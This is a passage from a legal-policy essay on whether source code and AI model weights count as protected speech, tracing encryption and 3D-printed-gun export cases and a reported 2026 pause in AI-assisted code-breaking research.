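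The panel did not hold that all software is speech, and it gave no opinion on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The dissenting judge thought source code was mostly a tool for making a machine do something.

The ruling lasted less than five months. In September 1999, two weeks after Vice President Gore announced the new encryption policy, the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case. The January 2000 rule then removed most of the restrictions Bernstein was challenging, and the larger panel never ruled. In 2003, a judge dismissed what was left of the case because Bernstein faced no real threat of prosecution.

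Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for his students. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained the programs. The trial court ruled against him, but in April 2000 the appeals court for his region reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional. It said that national security could outweigh the right to publish, but that the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would actually reduce it. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the revised export rules,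 and no ruling on them followed.

Writers often cite the opinion in Bernstein's case for the principle that code is speech, but it was withdrawn and is not binding. The opinion in Junger's case binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. In 2001 the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont went further by accepting that object code can be speech too, in a case about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. But it upheld an order against posting the program because the order was aimed at what the program did. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

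Junger's case also makes foreign availability relevant, because a court that asks whether a rule reduces a harm has to know whether people can get the same thing elsewhere. President Clinton's 1996 order had given foreign availability no role in encryption licensing.

### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol called the Liberator. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times within days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down while it decided whether they were munitions. The files stayed available on other websites.

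The group sued in 2015 and asked the court to let it post its files until the case was decided. In September 2016 the appeals court for Texas refused, by two votes to one, without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that waiting would cause the group only a delay if it won, whereas files it had already published could not be taken back if it lost. The dissenting judge thought the restraint was plainly unconstitutional.

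In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let the group publish. Several states sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the change because officials had not followed the proper procedures. In 2020 the government moved the files to the Commerce Department, under a new rule that requires a licence to post files ready for a printer. Another judge blocked that transfer until an appeals court ruled in 2021 that Congress had barred such challenges. After six years of lawsuits over the export rules, no appeals court had decided whether the government could require a licence to publish the files.

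For someone who wants to publish model weights, the 2016 ruling may matter more than the encryption cases. A court that is unsure of the law can usually leave things as they are while it decides, which would keep the weights unpublished. Model weights lose much of their value within a few months as better models appear, so a developer could win the case after the weights are no longer worth releasing.

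### Are model weights speech?

The case that model weights are speech begins by comparing them to a musical score. Only specialists can use either, but researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and publishing them lets others check the developer's claims about it. The Supreme Court held in 2011, in a case about the sale of doctors' prescription records, that creating and sharing information is speech. Weights are information, and a developer chooses the training data and corrects the model's answers to shape how it responds, much as an editor shapes a newspaper.

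The other side can point out that people neither write nor read model weights. Printing a model with a trillion weights, at two characters each and 5,000 characters a page, would take 400 million pages. The volunteers who scanned PGP could correct a misread line because they understood the program, but nobody could correct a page of weights that way. Most people download a model to run it. Weights are closer to object code, which the Bernstein panel did not rule on, than to a textbook, and some would say they are closer to a machine. In 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration used the same reasoning to justify its control on encryption software, citing the software's "functional capacity" to encrypt rather than any ideas it might convey.

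The comparison with an editor seems the weakest part of the first case because it relies on the model's answers being the developer's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to say that a chatbot's output was speech. The argument from research is better because it does not depend on the model's answers to customers.

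Even if weights are speech, a court would probably let the government regulate what they do, as one did with the DVD program, if the government could show that the rule would reduce a real harm. That would be hard to show for a model no better than ones already on the internet, and much easier for the first model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If weights are not speech, the government would need only a reasonable ground for its rule, and a developer's main protection would be whatever the licensing law provides.

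*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026), published in October by the legal website Lawfare, starts from this uncertainty. It argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The *Freedman* rules suggest that these could include a short deadline, written standards, and a requirement that the government go to court to defend a refusal. The rule for imaging satellites already gives officials a 60-day deadline. The letter that made Anthropic switch off its two newest models in June 2026 had none of these protections. It restricted access to a service, not the publication of weights, but the same officials would presumably write a publication rule as well.

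A scheme with these protections would be less likely to be struck down in court, and even if no court required them, they would help companies know what to expect. They would also make the government's job harder. Under the encryption rule of 2000, a company could ship its product after 30 days if officials had not objected. If officials missed such a deadline for a dangerous model, its release could not be undone. They would probably refuse whenever they were short of time, and judges would then have to assess technical evidence that might be classified.

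Even a licence for speech may not need all of these safeguards. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large gatherings in its parks without going to court over each refusal, because the permits did not depend on what people said. The city still needed clear standards and a way to appeal. A government lawyer would argue that a licence for weights is like the park permit, and a developer would argue that it is like film censorship. The Bernstein panel adopted the film comparison, but it ruled three years before the park case.

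### The pause in code-breaking research

In late 2026 the old dispute about cryptographic research returned, this time over discoveries by AI models. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

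The statement did not mention a pause, but news reports did. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The agency disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies have clearly kept some of their findings secret, but the claim that they stopped looking for more because the NSA asked rests on anonymous sources.

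The same two sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and would give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. One source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results if the government classified those results. That is very close to the "born classified" power that the NSA failed to get in the 1970s.

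Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the theory of cryptography, opposes any slowdown in research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems that people use, since defenders need time to respond. But people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but more attacks on existing ciphers would not obviously help it. The companies' joint statement cites her argument with approval.

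Her distinction separates the 1970s from 2026 quite well. The voluntary review of 1980 applied to finished papers, so it could delay publication but not discovery, which a pause does stop. If Chinese models are only about 90 days behind, as some estimates cited by one of the Reuters sources suggest, a pause of nearly two months takes up most of the lead that American companies could have used to warn everyone else.

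On the other hand, the NSA has a better reason for caution than it had then. Hellman and his colleagues at Stanford were publishing better ways to encrypt data, and the agency's main worry was that foreigners would use them. The 2026 findings are ways to break encryption that banks and governments still rely on. Security researchers ordinarily keep such findings secret for some months while people change their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027.

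In the 1970s, the researchers worked at universities that took legal advice and told them to go ahead and publish. Today a few companies have the strongest models, and each needs the government's goodwill. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results. VandeHei reports that officials have already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

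An informal government request can still be a prior restraint. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, even though the distributors were technically free to ignore the lists. In 2024 the Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them. A company that agrees with a request will not sue. If its researchers sued, they would have to show that the government, not their employer, had silenced them.

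Academics outside these companies remain free to look for the same weaknesses and publish them. They may find this harder with commercial AI models, because Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and the NSA's proposals would also limit what customers can do.
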